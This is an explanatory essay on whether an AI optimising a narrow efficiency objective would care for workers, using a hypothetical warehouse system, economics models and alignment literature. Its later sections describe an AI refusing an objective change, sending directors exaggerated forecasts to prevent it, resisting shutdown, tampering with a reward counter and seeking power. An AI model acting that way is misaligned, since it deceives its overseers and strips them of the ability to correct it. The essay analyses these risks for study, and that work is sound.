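# Can an AI built to maximise efficiency come to value human dignity and stability?

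## The question and a worked case

Companies use software to schedule shifts, buy energy and route goods, and they usually give it a measurable target, such as cost per parcel or output per dollar. AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it, call the target a *proxy* when it stands in for what people want but leaves part of it out. Here, *narrow optimiser* means a system that chooses whatever it expects to score highest on one such limited objective. People have long worried about these systems. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that reducing complex requirements to one simple measure leaves out many unstated constraints, which can lead to severe side effects that nobody foresaw.

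A hopeful reply is that leaving human dignity and stability out of the AI's objective may matter less than it seems. Exhausted workers make mistakes and quit, unrest interrupts supply, and polluted air makes staff ill. A system that understood this would have reason to look after workers, support a stable society and protect the environment, purely for the sake of efficiency. Whether it would then value human dignity and stability depends on what "value" means, what sort of system it is, and how long the good behaviour would last once circumstances changed.

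### A system that runs warehouses

A hypothetical AI system runs a chain of warehouses. Each week it assigns shifts, energy and materials at every site, including who works nights, how hard the cooling runs in August and how much packing material to order. The company has told it only to maximise net output, meaning the dollar value of goods shipped minus the cost of shipping them. The staff appear in its data as hours, wages, error rates and resignations.

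A *terminal goal* is something a system pursues for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something it pursues only because it helps to achieve another goal. The warehouse system's terminal goal is net output, while keeping forklifts charged and having staff turn up for work are instrumental goals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that people disagree about which human goals are terminal. A hedonist might name happiness, and a philosopher who puts duty first might name obedience to a moral law. There is no such disagreement about the warehouse system, because the company wrote down its terminal goal.

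Everyday English blurs the distinction. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, points out that "I want to save my sister's life" and "I want to give my sister penicillin" use the same verb, although the second wish would vanish if penicillin turned out to harm her. To pull the two apart, the essay sketches an idealised decision-maker. For each available action, it takes every outcome that might follow, multiplies the outcome's utility by its probability given that action, and adds up the results. Then it picks the action with the highest total:

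EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

In the warehouse, U(o) is the net output in outcome o, and P(o | a) is the system's forecast of the probability that action a leads to o. U doesn't include worker welfare, so two outcomes with the same net output get the same score, even if one of them leaves forty people with ruined backs. Welfare can affect the choice only through P. For example, if rested staff pack more boxes, an action that rests them makes high-output outcomes more likely.

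If someone shows the system that welfare is good for business, the evidence changes its beliefs (P) but not its utility function (U). The essay argues that when the utility function is fixed, instrumental value depends strictly on beliefs about facts, so it changes whenever those beliefs change.

### The safety programme

The system must decide whether to adopt a safety programme, with better lifting equipment and longer breaks in hot weather, that would cost $100,000 a year. Injuries and exhaustion make people leave, and each departure costs the company $7,000 in recruitment, training and the new worker's slower first weeks. The system predicts that the programme will prevent 20 departures a year, which would save $140,000. For simplicity, the example assumes that the programme affects output in no other way. It therefore adds $40,000 a year to net output, so the system adopts it.

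Two years later the company automates much of the picking and employs fewer people. The programme still costs $100,000 but now prevents only 10 departures, a saving of $70,000. Keeping it would lower net output by $30,000, so the system drops it. The programme would have helped each person still lifting boxes as much as before. The system made a different decision because its forecast changed, while its goal stayed the same.

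A cheaper way to retain staff could also end the programme. Suppose that, before any robots arrive, the system finds that a bonus which staff forfeit if they resign within the year would prevent the same 20 departures for $60,000. The bonus adds $80,000 to net output, compared with the programme's $40,000. The system switches to the bonus, and the staff stay but the injuries continue. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, state the general condition. An action has value as a means if the agent can expect a better result with it than without it, judged by whatever standard the agent uses to choose. How much value it has depends on costs, constraints and the available alternatives. For the system to keep the programme, welfare spending therefore has to add more to net output than anything else the system could do with the money.

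They caution that warehouses with safety programmes may ship more goods because they have good managers, who also happen to like safety programmes. A system that reasons correctly would estimate how much the programme itself adds, and might find that it adds little. But if its forecast misses the errors that tired people make, it will drop a programme that would have paid for itself. In that case, better evidence would help the staff, because the system would keep the programme.

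Workers do get something from being useful. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, compare someone who cares about nothing except baking one cake with a chef who bakes the same cake for the sake of a restaurant's long-term success. The lone baker does not mind if the oven melts afterwards. The chef does mind, because tomorrow's customers will need the oven, and for the same reason the chef leaves the eggs where the other cooks can find them. By the same logic, a warehouse system that is trimming the energy bill will not let the cooling fail if heat would drive away the people it needs next week. But the two writers concede that the chef might be perfectly happy to harm a taxi driver in another city, who has no part in the restaurant. Automation can move a warehouse worker from the position of the fellow cook to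 that of the taxi driver. (They go on to suggest building systems with no terminal goal at all, which would be a different machine from the one in the warehouse.)

The system can still affect workers' welfare when its objective omits it, because it can adjust break times, shift lengths and temperatures. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned that a system whose objective covers only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". *Dangerous Optimisation Includes Variance Minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, questions whether this holds in general, but accepts that it probably does when maximising pushes variables to values they would not reach naturally. Net output has no upper limit, so the warehouse system has reason to keep shortening breaks until the resulting errors and resignations reduce net output by more than the extra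 minutes add.

### Three things "value" can mean

While the programme is profitable, an onlooker might well say that the system values safety. That could mean that it treats safety as useful, follows a standing rule about safety, or cares about safety for its own sake. In all three cases, it would fund the programme. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe the same ambiguity in people. Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, and an AI assistant watching her cannot tell from that choice whether she likes vegetables or dislikes them but wants to be healthy.

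The three meanings come apart when the programme starts to lose money. A system that treats safety as useful drops it, as above.

Suppose instead that the company has a rule requiring every site to run a safety programme. Computer scientists call this a hard constraint. The system rejects every plan that breaks the rule before it compares the rest. *Optimization*, a section of an AI textbook on artint.info, defines a soft constraint as one that only attaches a cost, which the system weighs against its other costs. Under the hard constraint, the programme continues after automation, at a loss of $30,000 a year. But the system still looks for the best plan the rule allows, so if a $20,000 online course counts as a safety programme, it will buy the course. The rule also does nothing about dangers its drafters did not foresee, and anyone with the authority to repeal it can do so.

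A system that cared about safety for its own sake would have injuries in its utility function. Say that after automation the full programme prevents five injuries a year, and that the system counts each injury as a loss of $20,000 over and above any cost to the company. The programme is then worth $170,000 by the system's own reckoning, and it stays. The cheap course loses its appeal too, if it prevents no injuries. Yet caring about something for its own sake is compatible with trading it away. At $5,000 an injury the programme is worth $95,000, and even this system drops it. (Kant would have objected to the exchange rate itself, since he held that dignity has no price.)

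None of this decides whether safety really is good. Philosophers use "intrinsic value" for what is good in itself, regardless of what any agent pursues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains the idea through a chain of reasons. Helping people in need is good because it meets their needs, and we can then ask why meeting their needs is good. Eventually the answers end at something that is good in itself. In the warehouse case, the company wants net output because it pays wages and profits and gets goods to customers, and those matter because they improve people's lives. Most people value output as a means to something else, but the company has built a system that pursues it as an end in itself.

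Trying to repair the objective by adding rewards for good practice carries the same risk. Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a three-state model. An agent waits, usually for a long time, in a common state with a reward of 0. It then passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward M, and goes back to waiting. It can also stay in the intermediate state indefinitely. Suppose the designers mistakenly give the intermediate state a small positive reward, M/20, because it leads to the goal. If the waits are long enough, the best policy under this mistaken reward is to stay in the intermediate state forever. The agent then loses 1 at every step, the worst average result possible in the model, while the designers credit it with M/20. A company that rewarded its system for hours of safety training, because training tends to prevent injuries, would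 be taking a similar risk.

### Three kinds of system

Everything so far concerns a planner with a fixed written objective. Given that objective and the forecast, the arithmetic comes close to proving what the planner will decide. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) expects an intelligent agent to revise its subgoals routinely as it learns, but says it has reason to protect its final goals from change (goal preservation). He also holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis). But not every AI system is a planner. The AI Alignment Forum's reference entry *Terminal Value* warns that the concept of a terminal value does not usefully apply to all AIs.

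Engineers train most modern AI systems by repeatedly scoring a neural network's behaviour and adjusting the network until the scores are high. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what training optimises a system to do from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in but has no goal. In their main example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a blue door.

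Suppose the company had trained its warehouse system on simulated sites where well-rested staff always shipped more. The system might learn to pursue net output, low turnover or rested staff, or it might learn a bundle of habits with no single aim. All of these would score well in training, but they could lead to different behaviour once automation meant that output no longer depended on rested staff. The system might then keep the safety programme at a loss, which the planner would never do, or it might pursue some measure that nobody intended. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) lists goals that a trained AI could end up with, including its written specification, its developers' intentions, the reward itself and proxies for reward, and describes the uncertainty between them as extreme.

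A *language-model agent* is a large language model, a network trained to predict text, that acts over many steps with tools and gets its objective in written instructions. Here the company types "maximise net output" into a system that already has dispositions. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that such models first learn to simulate many characters from their training text, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the product behaves. Part of the evidence comes from experiments in which a model trained to write insecure code began to express a wish to harm people. This broader change did not appear when the training prompts openly asked for insecure code. The proposed explanation is that a malicious character would sabotage code, while writing bad code on request is merely obedient. Marks, Lindsey and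 Olah are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, a language-model agent might keep the safety programme because a decent assistant would, or cut it because the instruction suggests that it should act like a ruthless operations manager.

A language-model agent may also drift from its written objective. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that give an agent an explicit goal, expose it to competing objectives in its surroundings, and measure how far it drifts. So the calculation that determines a planner's decision does not determine the agent's, and the agent may never do that calculation. A humane decision by a language-model agent is therefore poor evidence of what a planner would do with the same figures.

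People who have thought about the question tend towards one of five answers. The most optimistic is that looking after people improves efficiency so reliably that a competent optimiser will do it and keep doing it. Sceptics answer that the system's goal is still efficiency, so it will look after people only as long as it predicts that doing so is efficient. Some think that a means can become an end, through training or by design, so that a system that began looking after people for efficiency's sake would continue even when it was no longer efficient. Others would change the objective, so that efficiency serves human ends and the system has to learn from people what those ends are. And some philosophers say that people whom a system treats well only for the sake of efficiency have already lost something, however good the treatment.

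## The case that looking after people pays

The most optimistic answer is that the warehouse system needs no new values. It dropped the safety programme because its figures were incomplete and it planned only a year ahead. With better information and a longer planning period, a competent optimiser would keep looking after people for the sake of output alone.

After automation, the programme fell $30,000 a year short of paying for itself, but that figure left out any effect on the people who stay. They may make fewer mistakes late in a shift or cover more readily for an absent colleague. Suppose 200 people still work there. The programme would break even if it led each of them to add $150 of output a year, or about 60 cents per working day. A system that tracked only resignations would miss this small effect, but a more competent one would look for it.

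The time horizon can matter even more. Suppose a cooling system costs $500,000 and saves $100,000 a year by reducing errors, sick days and resignations. It loses $200,000 over three years but gains $500,000 over ten. A manager who expects to change jobs in two years has little reason to buy it. Software doesn't change jobs to advance a career, so a system with a ten-year forecast could be a better employer than the manager it replaced.

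Companies that pursue profit face much the same choices as an AI built to maximise efficiency, and management scholars and economists have long argued over whether treating people decently is profitable. Their theories include most of the reasons a competent optimiser might find for doing so.

### Stakeholders and long-run value

A company's stakeholders are the people who affect it or whom it affects, such as workers, customers, suppliers and neighbours. Egels-Zandén and Sandberg, in *Distinctions in Descriptive and Instrumental Stakeholder Theory*, trace the usual division of the subject to a 1995 article by Thomas Donaldson and Lee Preston. Some researchers describe how companies treat stakeholders, and others argue about how companies should treat them. *Instrumental stakeholder theory* is the study of how that treatment affects ordinary business goals such as profit and growth. The name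 also refers to the claim that companies which manage with their stakeholders in mind will do relatively well on those goals, other things being equal.

Donaldson and Preston did not rest their own case on that claim. They thought that it lacked compelling evidence, and held that companies should treat the interests of all stakeholders as valuable in themselves. (How the evidence looks now is a matter for a later section.)

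In the same year, Jones (1995) gave a fuller account of why good treatment might pay. *Instrumental Stakeholder Theory* argues that companies which deal with stakeholders on the basis of mutual trust and cooperation gain an advantage over companies that don't. Jones, Harrison and Felps (2018) develop the idea in *How Applying Instrumental Stakeholder Theory Can Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage* by comparing two ways of doing business. A company at arm's length obeys the law and honours its contracts, but it bargains hard, exploits what the other side doesn't know, and changes partners when it finds a better price. A company that practises "communal sharing" makes open-ended promises, shares information and tries to settle disputes in ways that preserve the relationship. The second company spends less on drafting and enforcing contracts, attracts better partners and learns more from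 them. For example, packers will mention that the new shelf layout wastes ten steps an order if they trust the company not to raise their quota in return.

Jones and his co-authors ask why so many companies treat people selfishly if looking after them pays. Their answer is partly that generosity has costs. The other side may not return it, and the company may concede too much in bargaining or stay loyal to partners who are no longer useful. Changing a selfish culture is also costly. The benefits are most likely to exceed the costs where conditions change quickly, the work depends on knowledge, and the parties depend heavily on one another. By that reasoning, a competent optimiser would treat the engineers who keep the robots running better than packers who follow a fixed route.

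The economist Michael Jensen proposed a version that suits a narrow optimiser better. *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, first published in 2001, calls it *enlightened value maximisation*. A company should attend to its stakeholders much as stakeholder theory recommends, but settle every trade-off between them by choosing what adds most to the company's long-run value. Jensen opposed giving a company several objectives at once. A site might have $100,000 to spend when staff want longer breaks, customers want faster delivery and a supplier wants earlier payment. A manager told to serve all three, but not how to weigh them against each other, cannot work out what to do. Under Jensen's rule, the manager would spend the money where it adds most to long-run value. In that calculation, as in the warehouse system's, workers' interests matter as causes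 of future value.

Jones demanded more of companies than Jensen did. According to *The Normative Approach to Stakeholder Management*, a summary of later work by Jones and three colleagues, he thought that only companies genuinely committed to ethical principles gain the rewards of trust. Honesty is hard to fake, so a company that cooperates only for strategic reasons will struggle to keep up the sincere manner and the reputation that make others want to deal with it. The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on a related idea. If Jones was right, a narrow optimiser could understand the advantages of trust and still be unable to gain them.

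That objection may have less force against software than against a firm of people. People trust a cash machine to hand over the right money without supposing that it is sincere, and staff might come to rely in the same way on a scheduling system that had kept its promises for five years. Egels-Zandén and Sandberg point out that nearly all existing research measures what companies do and very little measures why they do it, so it doesn't settle the matter. But staff who know that the system is built to maximise output will want to know what stops it from breaking a promise when that would be profitable, and the answer has to come from its incentives.

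### Wages above the going rate

Economists have worked out those incentives most exactly for pay. An *efficiency wage* is one that an employer sets above the lowest that would fill the job, because the extra money brings in more than it costs. It might do so by reducing turnover, as the safety programme did. *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) studies a different benefit, the effort of workers whom the employer cannot watch all the time.

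Imagine that every warehouse pays the same and jobs are plentiful. If one of them fires a worker for slacking, the worker starts at another the next morning on the same money. Dismissal is no penalty, so the worker may as well slack. An employer who pays more than the others gives the worker something to lose. To find out how much more, Shapiro and Stiglitz compare the prospects of a worker who slacks with those of one who doesn't. Their model uses these quantities, here in thousands of dollars and in years:

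- w is the wage.
- e is the effort of doing the job properly, expressed as the money that would make up for it. A slacker makes no effort.
- b is the rate at which workers lose or leave the job for unrelated reasons, such as moving house.
- q is the rate at which the employer catches a slacker, who then loses the job.
- r is the rate at which workers discount future income.
- V is the lifetime value of being unemployed, including any benefits and the prospect of later jobs.

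Let S be the lifetime value of holding the job and slacking, and N the value of holding it and working properly. Then:

rS = w + (b + q)(V − S)

rN = w − e + b(V − N)

Both equations treat the job as an asset. The left side is the yearly return on it, and the right side is the yearly income plus the expected change in value if the job ends. The slacker saves the effort e but loses the job at the faster rate b + q. Rearranging shows how much better each worker's position is than unemployment:

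S − V = (w − rV) / (r + b + q)

N − V = (w − e − rV) / (r + b)

The worker does the job properly if N is at least as large as S. Substituting the two expressions and multiplying out gives q(w − rV) ≥ (r + b + q)e. Dividing by q then gives the lowest wage that prevents slacking:

w ≥ rV + (r + b + q)e/q

The term rV is the yearly equivalent of what the worker could expect without the job, and the last term is what the employer must add to it. Suppose r = 0.05, b = 0.15 and e = 10, so that $10,000 a year would make up for the effort. If q = 0.5, the employer takes two years on average to notice a slacker who stays in the job, and the last term is 0.7 × 10 / 0.5 = 14. The employer must then pay at least $14,000 a year more than the worker's life outside the job is worth. Of that, $10,000 only makes up for the effort. The other $4,000 leaves the worker better off, and even an employer with no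 concern for workers would pay it.

If q rises to 5, the employer catches a slacker after about ten weeks. The last term falls to 5.2 × 10 / 5 = 10.4, and the worker's gain shrinks from $4,000 to $400. Better monitoring therefore weakens the reason to pay well. Shapiro and Stiglitz note that employers who can choose how closely to watch their staff will trade monitoring against wages. For 200 workers the difference is $720,000 a year, if their outside prospects stay the same, and the warehouse system would spend up to that much on scanners and cameras. The competence that helps the system identify the value of good treatment also makes close supervision cheap. The case for generous pay is strongest where effort is hard to observe or a careless worker can do expensive damage, for instance to a robot.

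The mechanism also depends on unemployment being unpleasant. Acemoglu (2024), in *Efficiency Wages*, a set of lecture notes, restates the condition for a whole economy in which every employer behaves this way. With z for unemployment benefit and u for the unemployment rate, it becomes:

w ≥ z + e + (r + b/u)e/q

With the same figures, q = 0.5 and no benefit, the required wage is 71 when unemployment is 5% and 41 when it is 10%. Scarce jobs partly replace high wages as a reason to work hard. More generous unemployment benefits raise the required wage, so no employer in the model offers more than the law requires, even if workers badly want the insurance. Shapiro and Stiglitz think this may justify a legal minimum benefit. The result is awkward for the optimist, because the system has reason to pay its own staff well but also to prefer that life outside the warehouse be hard.

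### What monitoring cannot buy

A manager can watch people closely and still not get their goodwill. Akerlof (1982) examined this in *Labor Contracts as Partial Gift Exchange*, beginning with ten young women who recorded customers' payments on ledger cards at an American utility company. The sociologist George Homans had interviewed and observed them for six months. The company required 300 cards an hour and mildly rebuked anyone slower. The women averaged 353, and the two fastest reached 438 and 439.

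They had little to gain by working fast. All of them earned the same wage, and promotion usually brought more responsibility for no more money. Two of them had turned it down. The company kept careful records of each woman's speed, so in the terms of the last model q was high, but the penalty for slow work was slight. If the women had considered only their own interests, everyone who disliked the extra effort would have slowed down to 300. And if the fast workers enjoyed their speed, the company could have profited by raising their quotas, but it didn't.

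Akerlof explains this as an exchange of gifts. The women did more work than the minimum, and the company paid them more than they could have earned elsewhere and was lenient with the slower ones. Shared expectations governed how much each side gave, and a side that felt unfairly treated would give less. The women also cared about one another. Two of them averaged only 306 and 308 cards an hour, so a higher standard would have put them under pressure, and the whole group might have seen it as a poor return for its extra work. Homans found signs that something similar had happened a couple of years earlier, when relations with a former division head were strained and the women may have held back their output.

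This is the optimist's best reply to the arithmetic of monitoring. Cameras can help an employer enforce the 300, but the other 53 came from the women's own idea of a fair day's work. A system that used its records to push each packer to the limit could lose more output through lost goodwill than it gained through faster work. The forfeitable bonus in the warehouse example also looks worse, because staff who stay only to collect it, and go on getting hurt, have little reason to do more than the minimum. If 200 of them each gave up just $200 of extra output, the bonus would lose its $40,000 advantage over the safety programme.

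Akerlof's account does not require the employer to have feelings. He observes that people grow attached to the institutions they work for and treat them rather like persons, so they might do the same with an AI manager. It is less clear how far an employer can buy this attachment. *Putting Behavioral Economics to Work* (2006) describes a test with two short jobs, data entry for a university library and door-to-door fundraising. Workers who received a gift of extra pay worked considerably harder for the first few hours, but the effect wore off. A few hours among strangers is a poor model of the ledger office, where colleagues had time to form a shared idea of what was fair. Still, the result is evidence against relying on a single pay rise as a cheap way to improve morale.

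### Dealing with the same people again

Goodwill also depends on what staff expect the company to do next. Suppose it asks the packers to help redesign their routes and promises not to raise quotas afterwards. Once it has their ideas, it could raise quotas anyway and take the extra output. Whether a purely self-interested system would do so depends largely on how much it could gain from the packers' help in future.

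Say that each round of honest cooperation is worth 3 to the company. Breaking the promise yields 5 in that round, but the packers then stop helping, and every later round yields only 1. The *discount factor*, δ, is the weight that the system gives to the next round compared with the present one. At δ = 0.9, a gain of 1 in the next round counts as 0.9 now, and a gain of 1 in the round after that counts as 0.81. Adding up all the rounds gives:

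Honesty: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

Cheating: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Honesty pays when the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to:

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating, and the denominator is the gap between what the cheat gets now and what the company gets once trust has gone. At δ = 0.9, honesty is worth 30 and cheating 14. At δ = 0.3, honesty is worth about 4.3 and cheating about 5.4, so the system breaks its promise. Neither case relies on a court. Jones and his co-authors describe the general promises that close business partners make to each other as "sustained by the shadow of the future", or by the parties' own moral constraints. In this example, only the prospect of future business can sustain the promise.

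Such promises matter a great deal for the forfeitable bonus, because the company could save money by dismissing staff in the eleventh month. Shapiro and Stiglitz raise this difficulty for all arrangements that hold back part of a worker's pay. A reputation for honesty helps only up to a point, because applicants often don't know how an employer has treated people and can't easily tell a fair dismissal from an unfair one. A single AI system in charge of every site might have more at stake than a human manager, because once staff at one warehouse learn that it has cheated, staff at all the others have reason to expect the same.

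### Timber, air and a stable town

A company that uses up its surroundings loses future inputs, much as a company that cheats its workers loses future help, even though nature doesn't retaliate. Suppose the warehouse company owns a woodland that supplies its cardboard. It can cut only what grows back and get timber worth $3 million a year indefinitely, or fell everything at once for $40 million and get nothing afterwards. At a yearly discount factor of 0.95, the sustainable harvest is worth 3/(1 − 0.95) = $60 million, so the system keeps the woodland. At 0.9, the harvest is worth $30 million, so the system cuts the woodland down.

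Clean air and water can enter the calculation in the same way. Diesel fumes in the loading bay make the company's own staff ill, and a polluted river may raise the price of the water it uses. This reasoning covers only damage that costs the company money. If the wind carries the fumes to a town where nobody works for the company or buys from it, an optimiser with good information about the harm still has no reason to prevent it, unless the company would be fined or taxed for it.

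Social stability affects the discount factor. If unrest gives the whole business a one-in-ten chance of ending each year, the system should multiply its factor of 0.95 by 0.9, which gives 0.855. The woodland's value then drops from $60 million to about $21 million, and felling it becomes the better choice. The same risk makes it less worthwhile to train staff or to keep a promise to them. A system with long-term investments therefore has reason to support whatever keeps the peace, though a peace based on fear would serve it equally well if it lasted as long and cost no more.

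### What the argument assumes

The argument requires the company to be patient and the relationship to be likely to continue. If everyone knows that a site will close after ten rounds, the company has no reason to keep its promise in the tenth. The packers can foresee this and stop helping before then, so the company has no reason to keep its promise in the ninth round either, and so on back to the first. An uncertain end does less damage because it only lowers the discount factor. The argument could also fail if the system were ordered to maximise this quarter's output, even if it understood the effects on the following year.

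People must also be able to see how the system behaves. In the example, the packers discovered the broken promise at once. If they take one round longer, the company collects 5 twice before their help stops, and honesty pays only when the discount factor δ is at least about 0.71 (δ² ≥ 0.5). With a delay of two rounds, the threshold rises to about 0.79. A quota that rises by 1% a month, under a formula that staff can't inspect, might go unnoticed for longer than that. Giving the system better information doesn't meet this condition, because the workers are the ones who need to know.

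Finally, people must have some cooperation to withdraw. The company earned only 1 after the breakdown because it manages badly without the packers' help. If it could earn 2.5 without them, keeping its promise would be profitable only with a discount factor of at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.5) = 0.8. If robots let it earn 3, the packers' goodwill would add nothing to its earnings, and no amount of patience would make keeping the promise profitable.

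## The case that the goal stays the same and the care stays conditional

The optimist gives many reasons for the warehouse system to look after people, but all of them concern output. Sceptics can accept them all and still expect the system to look after people only while it forecasts that doing so will help output.

The argument comes mainly from three writers. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, described several tendencies he expected in advanced AI systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracted them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the idea into two separate claims in 2012 and built on them in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, warned against expecting human motives in machines at all.

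### What a demonstration changes

Suppose a consultant shows the system ten years of figures in which the sites that treated staff better also shipped more. The figures change P, the system's forecast, because a forecast can be wrong about the warehouse and data can correct it. They don't change U, its utility function, which is an instruction to score outcomes by net output and contains no description of the warehouse that data could show to be wrong.

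The consultant might instead show the system how much a ruined back hurts and why it is wrong to cause one. The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs, even beliefs about what is good, cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, the system could accept all this and carry on as before. Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis survives even if Hume was wrong. There may be moral truths that move anyone who fully grasps them, but a system could be very good at prediction and planning and still be unable to grasp them.

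Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction and planning. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. He may well be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning, for example at arranging his dental appointments for Tuesdays.

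The thesis is about which goals a superintelligence could have. Bostrom accepts that people might build one that values human welfare, though he thinks a simpler goal would probably be easier to build in. So we can't infer the warehouse system's goal from the thesis, and have to look at the company's written objective instead. But the thesis does undermine the hope that the system will become kinder just because it becomes more intelligent.

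### An offer that costs 5% of output

Now suppose the directors offer the system a new objective, which counts injuries as well as net output, and let it decide whether to accept. The chain's net output is $50 million a year. The system predicts that under the new objective it would spend money on safety well past the point where safety pays, and that net output would fall by 5%. It has to compare the two futures by some standard, and the only one it has is its present objective, so U is the same in both lines:

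EU(accept) = Σ P(o | accept) × U(o) = $47.5 million

EU(refuse) = Σ P(o | refuse) × U(o) = $50 million

The system refuses the change. It may correctly predict that injuries would fall, but U counts that fall only for its effect on output. If the system accepted, it would later rate the change a success under the new objective, but that later rating doesn't affect its choice now.

Goal preservation is an agent's tendency to protect its current goals. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a short lecture on his paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books and meets an arsonist. If the arsonist persuades it to adopt the goal of burning books, the agent will spend its future working against everything it now wants, so it has good reason to resist the change. Both Omohundro and Bostrom list exceptions, including cases in which adopting a new goal is the best way to serve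 the old one.

The argument applies only if the system meets three conditions that ordinary scheduling software doesn't. It must plan far enough ahead, because a scheduler that counts only this week's output loses nothing if its objective changes next month. It must be able to predict how a new objective would alter its own behaviour. And it must have some influence over the decision. If the directors can type in a new objective overnight, they will get the new behaviour whatever the system would have chosen, and the argument shows only that the change has to come from them. A system with influence would calculate that the change costs $2.5 million a year, so it would have reason to spend up to that much on preventing it, for instance by sending the directors forecasts that exaggerate the damage.

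The wording of the objective matters too. Omohundro describes a chess robot with an internal counter of games won. If its goal is to make the counter as high as possible, it can raise the counter directly instead of playing chess. A company that defined net output as the figure on a dashboard would run the same risk, because a system that could edit the dashboard would not need goods or packers to raise the figure.

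### What else net output recommends

Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same means are useful for very different terminal goals. Omohundro argues that a chess robot has reason to stop people from unplugging it, because it can't win games while unplugged. It also has reason to gather space, energy and materials, and he adds that such systems "do not particularly a priori care about who you hurt" in getting them. Yudkowsky makes a similar point, that people are "made out of atoms which it [the AI] can use for something else".

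Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an urge. He observes that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, but most people file one because of what happens if they don't. Sceptics think the warehouse system cares for its staff for the same kind of reason.

Evidence that unrest is expensive supports looking after workers, but it also shows that output depends on them, and a system can respond by depending on them less. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance each year of a strike that would cost $3 million, an expected loss of $300,000. Better conditions would remove the risk for $200,000 a year, a gain of $100,000. Leasing robots would cost $450,000 a year, but it would also remove the risk, because too few packers would remain to stop the site, and it would save $350,000 in wages. That is a gain of $200,000, so the system leases the robots.

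Land, water and electricity raise the same difficulty. The system has reason to keep the town calm and its air clean enough for the staff, but it also has reason to outbid the town for electricity in August. Giving the system a modest goal might not solve this. Bostrom considers an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recheck the count, as long as doing so didn't sacrifice anything else it valued. He allows that an agent may find further acquisition not worth the effort if it lacks technology that makes acquisition easy, or if it has rivals as strong as itself.

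Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, analyses such means with Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity. Certain conditions become necessary when an artefact pursues an end that people have imposed on it, over a long period and in a particular environment. Contented packers may be necessary to net output in a warehouse that relies on human labour, but they stop being necessary once robots replace them.

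Bostrom argues that people might be able to arrange matters so that a system whose goal is to calculate digits of pi does best by promoting human welfare. But if the system later expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity, its behaviour would change at once. In the less extreme warehouse case, the safety programme likewise ended when it stopped preventing enough resignations.

### A theorem about keeping options open

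In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and four colleagues tried to give part of this a mathematical basis. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad restates their results in simpler form before criticising them.

The agent in the model moves among a finite number of states. Each state carries a fixed reward, and the agent adds up the rewards it will collect, discounting later ones by a factor γ below 1. A policy is a rule for choosing a move in every state, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats. The power of a state s is how well the agent could do from there onwards, averaged over the rewards it might turn out to have:

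Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total discounted reward that the best policy earns starting from s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which is subtracted because power concerns the future. E is the average over possible reward functions, and the fraction at the front converts the total into a rate per step.

Suppose the warehouse system can either let the company switch it off, which leaves it permanently in state Off, or carry on into state A. From A it can move freely between A, B and C, or stay where it is. The rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to Off, A, B and C in 24 ways, each giving a different reward function. The power of Off is its average reward, 1.5. From A, the system can go straight to the best of the three running states and stay there. That state is worth 3 in 18 of the assignments and 2 in the other 6, so the power of A is 2.75. With γ at 0.9, carrying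 on is the better first move in 18 of the 24 cases.

Turner and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose the futures open from one state include a relabelled copy of all the futures open from another. Then, whatever probability the agent assigns to each reward function, the first state is more powerful under at least as many reassignments of the rewards as the second. They also proved that if two moves lead to regions the agent can't reach by any other move, and one region contains a relabelled copy of the other, optimal policies favour the larger region under at least as many reassignments as favour the smaller. Models usually represent shutdown as a single state with no way out, so optimal policies tend to avoid it. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but did not prove, that far-sighted optimal policies will also accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

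A result about optimal policies doesn't establish what trained systems do. Training rarely finds the best possible policy, and a trained network may pursue something other than its reward, or nothing in particular. Engineers also don't choose rewards at random. Thorstad illustrates this last point by imagining that he can help an old lady across the street, or rob, blackmail or murder her. Having several crimes to choose from doesn't make him likelier to commit one, even though most ways of shuffling his values among the four outcomes would favour a crime.

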